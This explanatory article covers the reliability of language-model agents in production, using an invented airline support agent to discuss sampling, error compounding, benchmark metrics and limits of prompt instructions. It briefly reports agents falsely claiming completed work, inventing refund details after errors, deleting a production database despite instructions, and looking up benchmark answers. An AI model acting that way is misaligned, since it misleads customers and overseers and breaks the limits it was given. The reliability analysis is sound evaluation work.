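# Making language model systems reliable in production: prompts, enforced rules, checks, retries and monitoring

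## What reliability means for a system built on a language model

The reliability of a system built on a language model is the probability that it does its work without failure for a stated period and under stated conditions. Companies use such systems to answer customers, write code and prepare insurance paperwork, usually with a person checking the output. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed the builders of 86 deployed systems and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025 for *Measuring Agents in Production*. Those builders named reliability as their top development challenge. Builders can improve reliability by changing the instructions the model receives or by changing the software around the model, which can block actions, test results, repeat attempts and keep records. Most systems need both approaches, which differ in what they can ensure and what they cost.

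### Models, prompts and agents

A language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any given text the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns those scores into probabilities. In the notation of *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), a token i with score z_i gets the probability

exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

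where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is a setting called the temperature. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Suppose that only three tokens are in play, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 the top token has a probability of 67%. Lowering T to 0.5 raises that to 87%, and raising T to 2 cuts it to 51%. As T approaches zero, the top token wins every time.

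A prompt is the text given to a model. The system prompt is the part that the developer writes and the model receives with every request. A model on its own only produces text, so developers let it act by having it write tool calls, which are structured requests to run a function, such as a database update. An agent is a language model that works in steps and acts through tools. The harness is the software around the model that supplies context, runs the tools, checks results and determines when to stop. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness. A run is one execution of the system on one task, from request to final state. A trace is the ordered record of the steps in a run, with inputs, tool calls and results.

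An airline support agent, invented for this example, has a system prompt containing the airline's policy, including a rule that customers cannot cancel a basic fare more than 24 hours after buying it. The harness gives the agent four tools, to look up a booking, cancel a booking, issue a refund or hand the conversation to a human. A customer who bought a basic fare three days ago writes that a relative has fallen ill, and asks the airline to cancel the ticket and refund the $420. In a correct run, the agent looks up the booking, compares the fare and purchase date with the policy, explains the refusal and leaves the database unchanged. In a wrong run, it cancels the ticket, which the airline's cancel function allows because it checks only that the booking exists.

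### Why the same request can end differently twice

Sampling is the most obvious reason that identical requests can have different outcomes. If the model gives 3% of the probability to wordings that lead to a cancellation, about three in every hundred identical requests will end with one. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) calls this intentional randomness, since the developer chose it, and distinguishes it from randomness caused by the hardware and software that run the model.

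Setting the temperature to zero removes only the intentional randomness. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds. A busy server may therefore compute slightly different scores from an idle one, which can change the token chosen when two are nearly tied. In a test reported in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the company sent one open model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 began giving his birthplace as "Queens,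 New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company used routines that add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, using such routines increased the processing time from 26 seconds to 42.

In an agent, a small difference can carry into the next tool call. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) collected 1,140 traces from six models on 19 tasks, repeating each request unchanged. The agents mostly picked the same tools in the same order (a mean similarity of 0.87) but varied more in the arguments they passed (0.69). On those tasks, the variation in arguments had no significant relation to whether the result was correct. It would matter more for an argument that has to be exact, such as a booking number.

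A system can also be consistently wrong. In the 8,000 runs behind *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), agents that took much the same path every time were usually right, except on hard questions. On those, 52 of the 61 consistent combinations of model and question were scored as incorrect. If a builder makes the airline agent fully deterministic, it may cancel this ticket on every attempt.

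### Reliability and average accuracy

The definition of reliability comes from ordinary software engineering. Lyu's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a handbook on the subject, defines reliability as the probability that software runs without failure for a specified time in a specified environment. A failure is a departure from the service that the user expects, and a fault is its cause. IEEE's *Software Reliability* adds that software does not wear out but fails when a particular input triggers a fault that was in the code from the start. When a language model samples its output, however, the airline agent can handle a request correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday with no change to the code or the input. Even a single fixed request therefore has a probability of failure, and there may be no faulty line to repair.

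Both qualifiers in the definition matter. Lyu allows the period to be measured in natural units such as transactions instead of hours. Suppose the airline agent handles each request correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the others, and receives 200 requests a day. Its average accuracy is 99%, but the probability of a day without a failure is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

Lyu describes the environment with an operational profile, which lists the operations the software performs and how often each occurs. Suppose the agent is right on 98% of ordinary requests and 60% of forbidden cancellations. If forbidden cancellations make up 5% of the test cases, it scores 96%. After a storm, they might make up 30% of live requests, and the agent would be right 87% of the time.

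An average also hides how failures fall. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that accuracy cannot tell an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails at random equally often. They score the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed, and then average over tasks. An agent that always passes 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 20 gets a consistency of 1. One that passes every task 80% of the time gets 0.36. Both have an accuracy of 80%, but a builder could route the first agent's 20 known failures to human staff, and has no such option with the second. (Two measures built on repeated runs, pass@k for at least one success in k and pass^k for k out of k, make the same difference visible.)

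Rabanser and colleagues add three properties to consistency: robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and limits on how much harm a failure does. They leave the last out of their overall score because, they argue, averaging would hide a rare catastrophe. That seems right for the airline too. A misspelled name in a reply and a wrongly refunded ticket each count as one failure, but the wrong refund does more harm.

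### Silent failure

When the airline agent cancels a ticket it is not allowed to cancel, the tool call has the right format, the booking system returns a success code, the agent sends a polite confirmation and the customer thanks it. This is a silent failure, a wrong outcome that raises no error and looks like success. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists this type among fifteen failure modes and describes it as output that is valid in form but violates business rules.

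The same request can also fail silently if the agent writes that it has cancelled the ticket and refunded the money when it has done neither. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked for such false claims in 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a simulated customer-service test that compares the final state of a database with the correct one. In the airline part, 393 of 1,797 runs failed. In 45% of those failures the agent claimed to have completed the task, and in 38% it admitted that it could not; the rest were ambiguous. Advani sorted the closing messages by matching phrases, and human readers agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of a sample of 200. In the telecom part, where the simulated customer could check the current state independently, only 3% of failures were false claims. Advani does not treat the contrast as proof that the independent check made the difference, since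 telecom tasks differ in other ways.

These two failures need different remedies. Comparing the agent's message with the database catches the false claim but not the forbidden cancellation, where the message matches the database and the agent broke only the policy.

Ordinary software tests do not rule out silent failures. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) follows a personal-assistant system, in continuous use since March 2026, that failed silently despite 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated checks on its configuration and rules. In the most dangerous cases, the model turned an error into fluent, plausible content for the user. For the airline, a booking lookup might time out and the customer might receive an invented refund date.

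### How errors compound

An agent's run has many steps, and a mistake in one can ruin the whole run. If a task requires all n of its steps to succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the task succeeds with probability pⁿ. With ten steps that each have a 95% chance of success, the task has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of success.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
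|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

For a ten-step task to succeed 95% of the time, each step has to succeed about 99.5% of the time. Pan and colleagues found that 68% of deployed agents take at most ten steps before a human intervenes, and that teams deliberately give up some capability to keep control.

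Wang and colleagues call the formula only a baseline, because real steps are not independent and agents can recover from mistakes. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested it directly by giving 19 models small jobs that involved calls to web services, first singly and then in chains of up to 20 dependent jobs. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single jobs, which predicts a pass rate of about 35% for chains of 20, but it passed 72.7%. Across all the models, the predicted rate was 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4%, excluding two groups of chains with tasks that no model could pass.

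Part of that gap comes from the grading, which covered the final job and whatever it depended on, but not every intermediate detail. The rest arises because a model that copes with the early jobs in one simulated setting tends to cope with the later ones. For example, an agent that never errs on half of its tasks and gets each step right 90% of the time on the other half has an average step accuracy of 95%. It completes 67% of ten-step tasks, whereas it would complete 60% if every step on every task had a 95% chance of being right.

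Mistakes also cluster. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In runs where every step was labelled, a wrong step made the next one roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. After a first mistake, the agent still solved the task in 30.5% of runs and never detected the mistake in 38.5%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a related pattern, self-conditioning, in which an agent repeats or builds on its own earlier errors. In that paper's manual review, 20% to 48% of failures resembled this pattern, depending on the benchmark, though judging individual steps is subjective.

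Recovery matters as much as the error rate. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. With no recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of returning to clean, about 60% survive. These probabilities are made up, but the example shows why a check partway through a run can help more than a slightly better language model, provided the check is accurate enough.

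### Where a builder can intervene

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, argues that finishing such a task depends increasingly on the harness around the model and less on the model itself. The airline agent's builder could act in six places, the first of which is the prompt. The builder can state the cancellation rule more clearly or add examples of refusals. Either change alters the probabilities of the model's possible outputs, but some chance of a cancellation may remain. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

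The builder can also limit which actions the agent may take. A gate is a fixed rule in code that allows or rejects a proposed action before it takes effect. Here, it would compare the fare type and purchase date with the policy each time the agent tries to cancel. A program, a second model or a person can then check the result before the customer sees it. If a check fails, the harness can repeat the attempt, which is harmless for a draft reply but risky for a refund that may already have gone through.

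The last two places are the trace, which records the agent's steps, and the monitoring of live use. A trace shows whether the agent looked up the purchase date before it cancelled, so staff can find where a bad run went wrong. Monitoring lets staff look across many runs for changes that no test before release could have included, such as a new fare class, a storm that triples cancellation requests, or a model update from its provider.

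## Measuring reliability before release

Before releasing a system, its builder can estimate how often it will fail and how seriously. The builder collects tasks from real cases, defines the correct final state for each, and runs the system several times on every task. The builder also runs it with reworded requests and with tools that sometimes fail, records how confident the system is in its results, and grades policy violations by severity.

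### Tasks and their correct final states

Tasks for the airline agent could come from past conversations between customers and staff. A random sample would match the mix of requests the agent will receive, but might include very few requests for forbidden cancellations. The builder can add more of these, as long as the overall score weights each type of request by its share of live traffic. Some tasks should stay unused until the prompt is finished, because a prompt repeatedly adjusted to the same tasks may work only on those tasks.

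Each task needs a starting database, a customer with a request, and a correct final state. The customer-service benchmark tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, structures its tasks this way and uses a language model to play the customer. For the customer with the $420 basic fare, the correct final state is an active booking and no refund.

*Veritas* (2026) counts two dozen airline tasks in tau2-bench whose reference solution never changes the database. An agent that does nothing would leave the database in the same state, so for these tasks the builder also has to check what the agent told the customer.

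The correct final state should include everything the agent should leave unchanged. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents 201 tasks that test for unauthorized side effects. In one type of task, a user asks the agent to move a review meeting to 11am, and the meeting includes people from outside the company. An agent that moves the meeting but also sends the outside attendees unsolicited invitations has done something the user did not authorize. In another type, the user asks the agent to forward an email, but two messages from the same sender have the same subject, so the agent should ask which one the user means.

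### Repeated runs

Three measures summarize repeated runs. Suppose that a system succeeds on a given task with probability p, independently each time. For that task:

- pass@1 = p, the probability that a single run succeeds
- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds
- pass^k = p^k, the probability that all k runs succeed

The score for a whole test is the average over its tasks. Both of the earlier systems have an accuracy of 80%, but system A always solves the same 80% of tasks, while system B solves each task 80% of the time.

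| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

System B scores almost perfectly on pass@5, which is the right measure when something, such as a test suite for code, can pick out the successful run. An airline customer gets only one run. If five customers make the same request, pass^5 is the probability that all five receive the right answer. It should be calculated for each task and then averaged, because raising the average accuracy of 0.80 to the fifth power gives 0.33 for both systems, which is wrong for system A.

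The builder does not know p and has to estimate these measures from a limited number of runs. Suppose four out of five runs succeed. The five runs form ten pairs, and six of those pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.60. Every pair contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1.

Outcome consistency, (2p − 1)², is calculated from p, the observed share of runs that succeed. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all the runs agree, 0.36 if one differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two. A small number of runs tends to make a system look more consistent than it is. A system that succeeds exactly half the time should score 0, but over five runs it will average 0.20, because chance makes some sets of runs lopsided. Scores are comparable only between systems with the same number of runs per task.

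### Reworded requests and faulty tools

Customers phrase the same request in many ways. One might write "I need to cancel my booking because a relative is ill", and another "hi can u cancel my flight, family emergency". To test whether a system handles this variation, the builder rewords each task without changing its meaning and divides the new accuracy by the original accuracy. A system that falls from 80% to 68% scores 0.85. Someone should read the rewordings before the test, since one that drops a booking number has changed the task.

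To test how the agent handles faults, the builder puts software between the agent and its tools that sometimes returns a timeout, an error or a truncated reply. The score is again the ratio of the two accuracies, here with and without faults. For the airline, a particularly useful test would be a refund tool that pays the money and then reports a timeout, to see whether the agent pays twice. The builder can also change the data format, for instance by returning a departure time as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". *ReliabilityBench* (2026) combines repeated runs, altered requests and injected faults in one framework.

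### Stated confidence

If an agent's confidence is informative, the harness can send its doubtful cases to staff. After each run, the harness asks the model how likely its result is to be correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. Three scores then compare the answers with the actual results:

- Calibration measures whether stated confidence matches the success rate. The builder groups runs by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, averages the gaps weighted by group size, and subtracts the result from 1. If an agent reports 90% confidence on ten tasks and gets six right, its calibration is 0.70.
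- Discrimination measures whether successes get higher confidence than failures. It is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. If three successes have confidence of 90%, 80% and 60%, and one failure has 70%, discrimination is 2/3.
- The Brier score combines the two. It is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence as a fraction and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A success at 90% confidence adds an error of 0.01, and a failure at 90% adds 0.81.

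Rabanser and colleagues contrast an agent that always reports 70% confidence with one that reports 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. The scores below assume that both agents get seven out of ten tasks right.

| Score | Always 70% | 95% or 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.79 | 0.97 |

The agent that always reports 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the airline choose which requests to pass to staff. The other agent's confidence is slightly miscalibrated but separates every failure from every success.

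### Grading violations by severity

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists errors from airline runs of tau-bench. One agent refunded $200 for a delayed flight when the policy allowed $100. Another charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a $1,000 budget.

Rabanser and colleagues give a low-severity violation a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1, and count only the worst violation in each run. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity. Suppose three runs in 100 have a low-severity violation and one has a high-severity violation. The average severity is 0.44, and the safety score is 1 − 0.04 × 0.44, or 0.98. That looks reassuring even though one run in 100 did serious harm. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic, so the airline would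 do better to count severe violations separately and set a limit on them.

Grading should cover the whole trace. If an agent skips the identity check and then changes the right booking for the right customer, it passes a test that only compares databases. But the same shortcut would let a stranger change the booking.

### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University applied these measures to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 26 airline tasks from tau-bench and 165 questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. Each agent ran each task five times, with the temperature set to zero where the model allowed it.

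The language model GPT-4o reworded each task five ways in the style of real users, with typos and abbreviations. In the fault test, each tool or service call had a 0.2 probability of a fault, most often a timeout, a server error or a refusal because of too many requests. The agents rated their own confidence after each task, and GPT-4o judged the violations. The team calculated twelve metrics from this data.

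| Property | Metrics | Newer models compared with older ones |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome; mix of actions; order of actions; use of resources | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Tool faults; changed formats; reworded requests | Faults and formats already near the maximum; modest gains on rewording |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score | Calibration clearly better; discrimination better on tau-bench but flat or worse on GAIA |
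| Safety | Share of tasks without violations; severity of violations | Markedly fewer violations |

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability, which averages the first three properties, rose only slightly. The gains were moderate on tau-bench and barely visible on GAIA. One explanation the team offers is that tau-bench gives agents a small set of tools in a simulated setting, whereas GAIA requires them to use the open web, where more can go wrong.

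Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of solving a task. On the study's dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the agent with the lowest accuracy (16.7%) has an outcome consistency of 0.80 because it mostly fails the same tasks every time. An agent with an accuracy of 79.1% has an outcome consistency of 0.81.

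The dashboard also shows how much calibration and discrimination can differ. Its most accurate agent, at 80.0%, scores 0.80 on calibration but 0.54 on discrimination, where 0.50 is chance. If the airline sent that agent's least confident cases to staff, it would catch only slightly more errors than by picking cases at random.

Rewording hurt the agents more than tool faults did. The 15 agents on the dashboard have an average robustness score of 0.86 for rewording and 0.97 for faults, and every agent scores lower on rewording. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on tau-bench, but the accuracy of several models fell sharply on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can start a completely different web search.

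The fault test was milder than its 0.2 fault probability suggests. In Rabanser and colleagues' published pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail in only 10.5% of cases, so a lasting fault reaches the agent in about 2% of calls. The comparison is a good reason to test rewordings, but it does not show that an agent would cope with a booking system that is down for ten minutes.

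The study has other limits. It used one harness for each benchmark, and a different harness might produce a different profile. A language model graded the violations, and judge models make mistakes. The study also converted the judge's scores to severity levels leniently. For example, the metric counts a score of 7 out of 10 as medium severity, but the judge's instructions describe it as high.

The dashboard has no results for models released after May 2026, so its scores may not hold for later ones. Princeton corrected the formula for outcome consistency after the first version of the study. The old formula gave a score of 0 to any task whose runs did not all have the same outcome, so older consistency scores are unsuitable for comparison.

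### How many runs are enough

Suppose the airline agent completes 100 test runs without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be well above zero. If it fails with probability f on each run, independently, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − f)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for f gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

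The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. So 100 runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3%, and 300 show that it is below about 1%. A single failure in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%.

A system that handles 200 requests a day needs a failure rate below about 0.026% to have a 95% chance of getting through the day without a failure. Showing that the rate is that low would take roughly 11,700 test runs without a single failure.

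The rule applies separately to each type of request. If only 20 of the 300 clean runs involved forbidden cancellations, the bound for those is about 15%, compared with 1% overall.

The bound also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble live use. Five runs of each of 26 tasks make 130 runs, which would give a bound of 2.3% on the failure rate if all of them passed. But if the agent behaves the same way on every run of a task, the repeats add no information, and the bound is closer to 3/26, or 12%. Repeated runs show how consistent an agent is on the tasks in the test, but the builder needs more tasks to learn how it will do on others.

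Small tests make average accuracy uncertain too. If an agent solves 80% of 26 tasks, with one run each, the margin of error on its accuracy is about 15 percentage points. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns that rankings of agents change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the choice of judge.

### Errors in the test itself

All of these measures depend on the answer key giving the right final state for each task. The original airline part of tau-bench had 50 tasks, and 24 of them had faults in the answer key or the task description, which is why Rabanser and colleagues used only 26. They took the list of faults from *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which describes one case in detail. The airline's policy allows a compensation certificate for a delayed flight only after the agent has changed or cancelled the booking. The customer wanted neither, but the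 answer key required a $150 certificate anyway, so an agent had to break the policy to pass.

According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the 26 remaining tasks, some of the discarded answer keys included flight cancellations that the policy forbids. In the example of the $420 ticket, such a key would mark the wrong run as correct, and a builder who adjusted the prompt to improve the score would teach the agent to break the rule.

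Faulty tasks can have a large effect on scores. In an earlier round of the Princeton tests, GPT-5.2 at a very high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 51.6% on all 50 tasks and 67.7% on the 26 sound ones, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* pages for the original and clean sets. Those figures imply about 34% on the 24 faulty tasks. The gap may partly reflect harder tasks among those discarded, but calibration also rose, from 0.68 to 0.81. That is consistent with faulty answer keys, which make an agent look overconfident when it is confident and right.

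Repeating the runs does not by itself expose errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong, a perfect agent fails the task every time and gets a consistency score of 1. But when a strong agent reaches the same "wrong" final state in all five runs, someone should check the key before changing the agent.

Tau-bench had wrong answer keys, and its maker, Sierra, has since added many corrections from users. Other benchmarks have had similar errors. Terminal-Bench (2026), which tests command-line work, corrected 28 of its 89 tasks in May 2026, and one agent's score rose by 12.1%.

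Before testing any agent, a builder can find some faults in the test by running two simple programs through it. One carries out the reference solution and should pass. The other does nothing and should fail wherever the task requires a change. *Veritas* tried this on 66 tasks from a later version of Terminal-Bench, and the reference solutions for 22 of them failed their own tests in the paper's setup.

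An agent may also find the answers to the test. The Princeton team found that its GAIA agents could open a file containing the correct answer to each question, and that many had gone straight to websites that host copies of the benchmark. The team removed the answers from the file and blocked common sites. For the airline, the equivalent precaution is to store the correct final states and the staff's notes on how each case ended where the agent's tools can't search.

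## What instructions in the prompt can secure

An instruction in the prompt can make a result much more likely, but can't guarantee it. The instruction is part of the text that the model continues, so it shifts the scores of the possible next tokens, but the softmax gives every token with a finite score a probability above zero. Suppose the airline agent is about to either refuse or cancel, and refusing scores 3.5 higher. At a temperature of 1, cancelling has a probability of 2.9%. A clearer rule might widen the gap to 6 and cut the probability to 0.25%, so that 1,000 forbidden requests would lead to two or three wrong cancellations instead of 29.

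Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the risk, because a customer who words the request differently may still get the wrong result.

### What prompts do well

A prompt can supply facts the model could not otherwise know, such as the airline's 24-hour limit. It can state a goal, such as settling each request in one conversation where the policy allows. It can also set a tone and give rules that need judgment. "Be sympathetic to a customer with a sick relative, but don't hint at an exception" takes one sentence in a prompt and would be very hard to write as code.

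Models follow instructions like these fairly well. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models conversations of up to ten turns and graded the final reply. The models met 90.6% of requirements such as tone, persona and scope, but only 37.5% of rules about exact form, such as placing a keyword at a particular position. Part of that gap comes from the choice of rules, since few real prompts specify a keyword's position. Judge models also graded most of the tone and scope requirements, and changing the judge shifted a model's share of fully compliant replies by 7 points on average.

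*LIFT* (2026), a test with rules for particular sections of a document, suggests the opposite for weaker models. Their scores fell more when the added rules needed a judge than when a program could check them.

### Many rules at once

Real prompts contain many rules. The agent instructions in *AGENTIF* (2025) average 1,723 words and about 12 requirements. Suppose a prompt has twenty rules, and the model follows each one in 98% of its replies, independently of the others. It then follows all twenty in about 67% of replies (0.98²⁰). A test that measures the share of rules followed would score this model at 98%, although a third of its replies break at least one rule. To follow all twenty in 95% of replies, the model would have to follow each rule about 99.7% of the time.

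Multiplying the rates at which a model follows individual rules accurately predicts how often it will follow them all only if each rate is measured with the other rules present. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten compatible rules for a piece of writing and up to six style rules for a piece of code. When they predicted the success rate for ten rules from the rates at which a model followed each rule alone, they were off by 34 percentage points on average. When they used rates measured with the other nine rules present, the error was 2 points. A model can follow a rule far less often when it is given others as well. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept its lines of code within a maximum length 99% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 20% of the time when there were five more.

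A builder can't test every combination of rules, so Harada and colleagues also fitted a curve that uses only the number of rules, n:

P(all rules followed) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b·n)))

The constants a and b come from test results for the model being used. The curve predicted success to within about 10 points, even for combinations of rules left out of the fitting data. Predicting results for more rules than the data covers is riskier. When predicting the result for ten rules, a curve fitted to prompts with up to nine was off by 3 points, while one fitted to prompts with up to five was off by 15. For a prompt with twenty rules, the builder should test with close to twenty.

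Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer ones show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with one to twelve compatible rules, and used programs to check every rule. With eight rules, the models followed 41% of the individual rules on average, but all eight in only 5.7% of replies. The best model, GPT-5.5, fell below 50% at seven rules, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

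Vasileva's rules are stricter than most in real prompts. One bans a letter from the whole reply, and another requires each sentence to be longer than the last. Rules about structure, such as the number of sentences or paragraphs, lost reliability twice as fast as rules about words, and a rule banning a single word lost almost none. Failures were nearly independent, except where two rules depended on the same feature. For example, a reply with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that relies on that number.

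*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested prompts with up to 160 rules for writing a short essay. Every prompt included five rules that set the word-count range, the number of paragraphs, the first word and the closing sentence, and banned exclamation marks. The other rules required or banned particular words. The table shows the share of essays that followed every rule, with each figure based on 160 essays.

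| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

If Sonnet 5's failures were independent, its results would mean that it followed each rule 99.4% of the time when given ten rules and 96.5% when given 40. The rate per rule would have fallen even though the added rules were about words, which were the easier kind to follow.

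### Why the limits differ so much

There is no single number of rules that a model can handle. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) introduced IFScale, a test that asked 20 models to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 required words. The best model included 68% of the 500 required words. The strongest models were almost perfect up to about 150 required words and then declined. Others declined steadily from the start, and the weakest fell quickly to between 7% and 15%. At high counts, most errors were complete omissions, and models rarely substituted a related form such as "accountable" for "accountability".

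Those scores are out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) repeated the test in May 2026 and found that newer models could include all 500 words. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words when given up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. Past their limits, some models refused the task or stopped partway through.

Arize, which sells monitoring software, concludes that prompts can now be extremely detailed, with up to about 2,000 instructions, but concedes that the test measures only whether words appear. A required word has to appear only once in a long report, whereas a rule about sentence length applies to every sentence. GPT-5.5 can include thousands of required words and still fail more than half of Vasileva's sets of seven rules. Even a model that includes 99% of 5,000 required words misses about 50, which would matter if each were a clause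 of the airline's policy.

Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, tried to measure how many rules a model can follow when the rules are equally hard and never conflict. Each rule was to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, a small older model, could handle 37 or 38 such rules with 95% of the replacements correct, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text had to be replaced. The number of rules a model can follow therefore depends on how often they apply. For the airline, adding a rule about travelling with a parrot would probably reduce the model's accuracy less than adding a rule about the wording of every sentence.

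### Rules that conflict

Some sets of rules are impossible to follow. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) asked three models for advice under random sets of 1 to 20 rules, drawn from a pool of 22. The models followed a single rule about 96% of the time. When given 20 rules, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%.

Anand and Chattaraj kept contradictory sets of rules because nobody screens real prompts for contradictions. One rule required the whole reply to be valid JSON, a data format for programs, while others required markdown headers, which are lines that begin with "##". Valid JSON cannot contain such a line. Another pair demanded at most 50 words and at least 150. Of the 231 possible pairs, 15 are logically impossible to satisfy together, and nine of those involve JSON. With twenty of these rules, any reply must break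 at least two to four, depending on the set, so the best possible score is between 80% and 90%, and the three models scored well below that.

Other rules are compatible, but the model doesn't follow them together. To find these pairs, Anand and Chattaraj compared how often a model followed both rules with the product of its rates for each rule alone. For about 12% of the 216 satisfiable pairs, the joint rate was significantly lower than the product. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always followed "exactly five bullets" on its own, and always followed a rule requiring an assumptions section with at least two items, but it never followed both together. It may have listed the assumptions as extra bullets, pushing the total above five. If so, the builder could ask for five bullets in total and for the assumptions as numbered lines.

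These failures raise no error. In one test with eight rules, GPT-5-mini returned valid JSON but broke four other rules, including those for a summary line and an assumptions header.

Conflicts account for only part of the decline. GPT-5-mini had the fewest conflicting pairs of the three models but the lowest score, and Vasileva's models declined even on sets that contained no contradictions. To produce those sets, Vasileva's software rejected about 32% of random combinations of four rules and 98% of combinations of twelve. Ordinary business rules are looser, but they can conflict too. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on tasks such as marketing emails with up to 20 rules, and found that some pairs of rules helped each other and others conflicted. For example, one rule requires the body to be two or three paragraphs, and another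 requires it to be lists.

The airline's prompt could easily end up with conflicting rules as different departments add to it. One rule might require the agent to settle every request in a single conversation, and another might require it to pass any request that mentions illness to staff. Both apply when a customer mentions a sick relative. The builder has to decide which rule takes priority and write that into the prompt, because otherwise the model may follow different rules from one run to the next.

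### Long conversations

Xu and colleagues found no decline between four and ten turns. The models followed rules from the opening message as often as rules from the last message. Models follow rules less reliably in longer conversations. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 50-turn conversations, with rules taken from real chats, such as "Don't use any pronouns." At each turn, a judge model checked whether the reply followed every rule in force. The table shows how far accuracy fell between the first turn and the last. The best model was Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and the other ten were open-weight models.

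| Rules | Average of all models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| One rule from the start | 26% | about 12% |
| Three rules from the start | 38% | 25% |
| One rule at the start, two added later | 63% | 40% |

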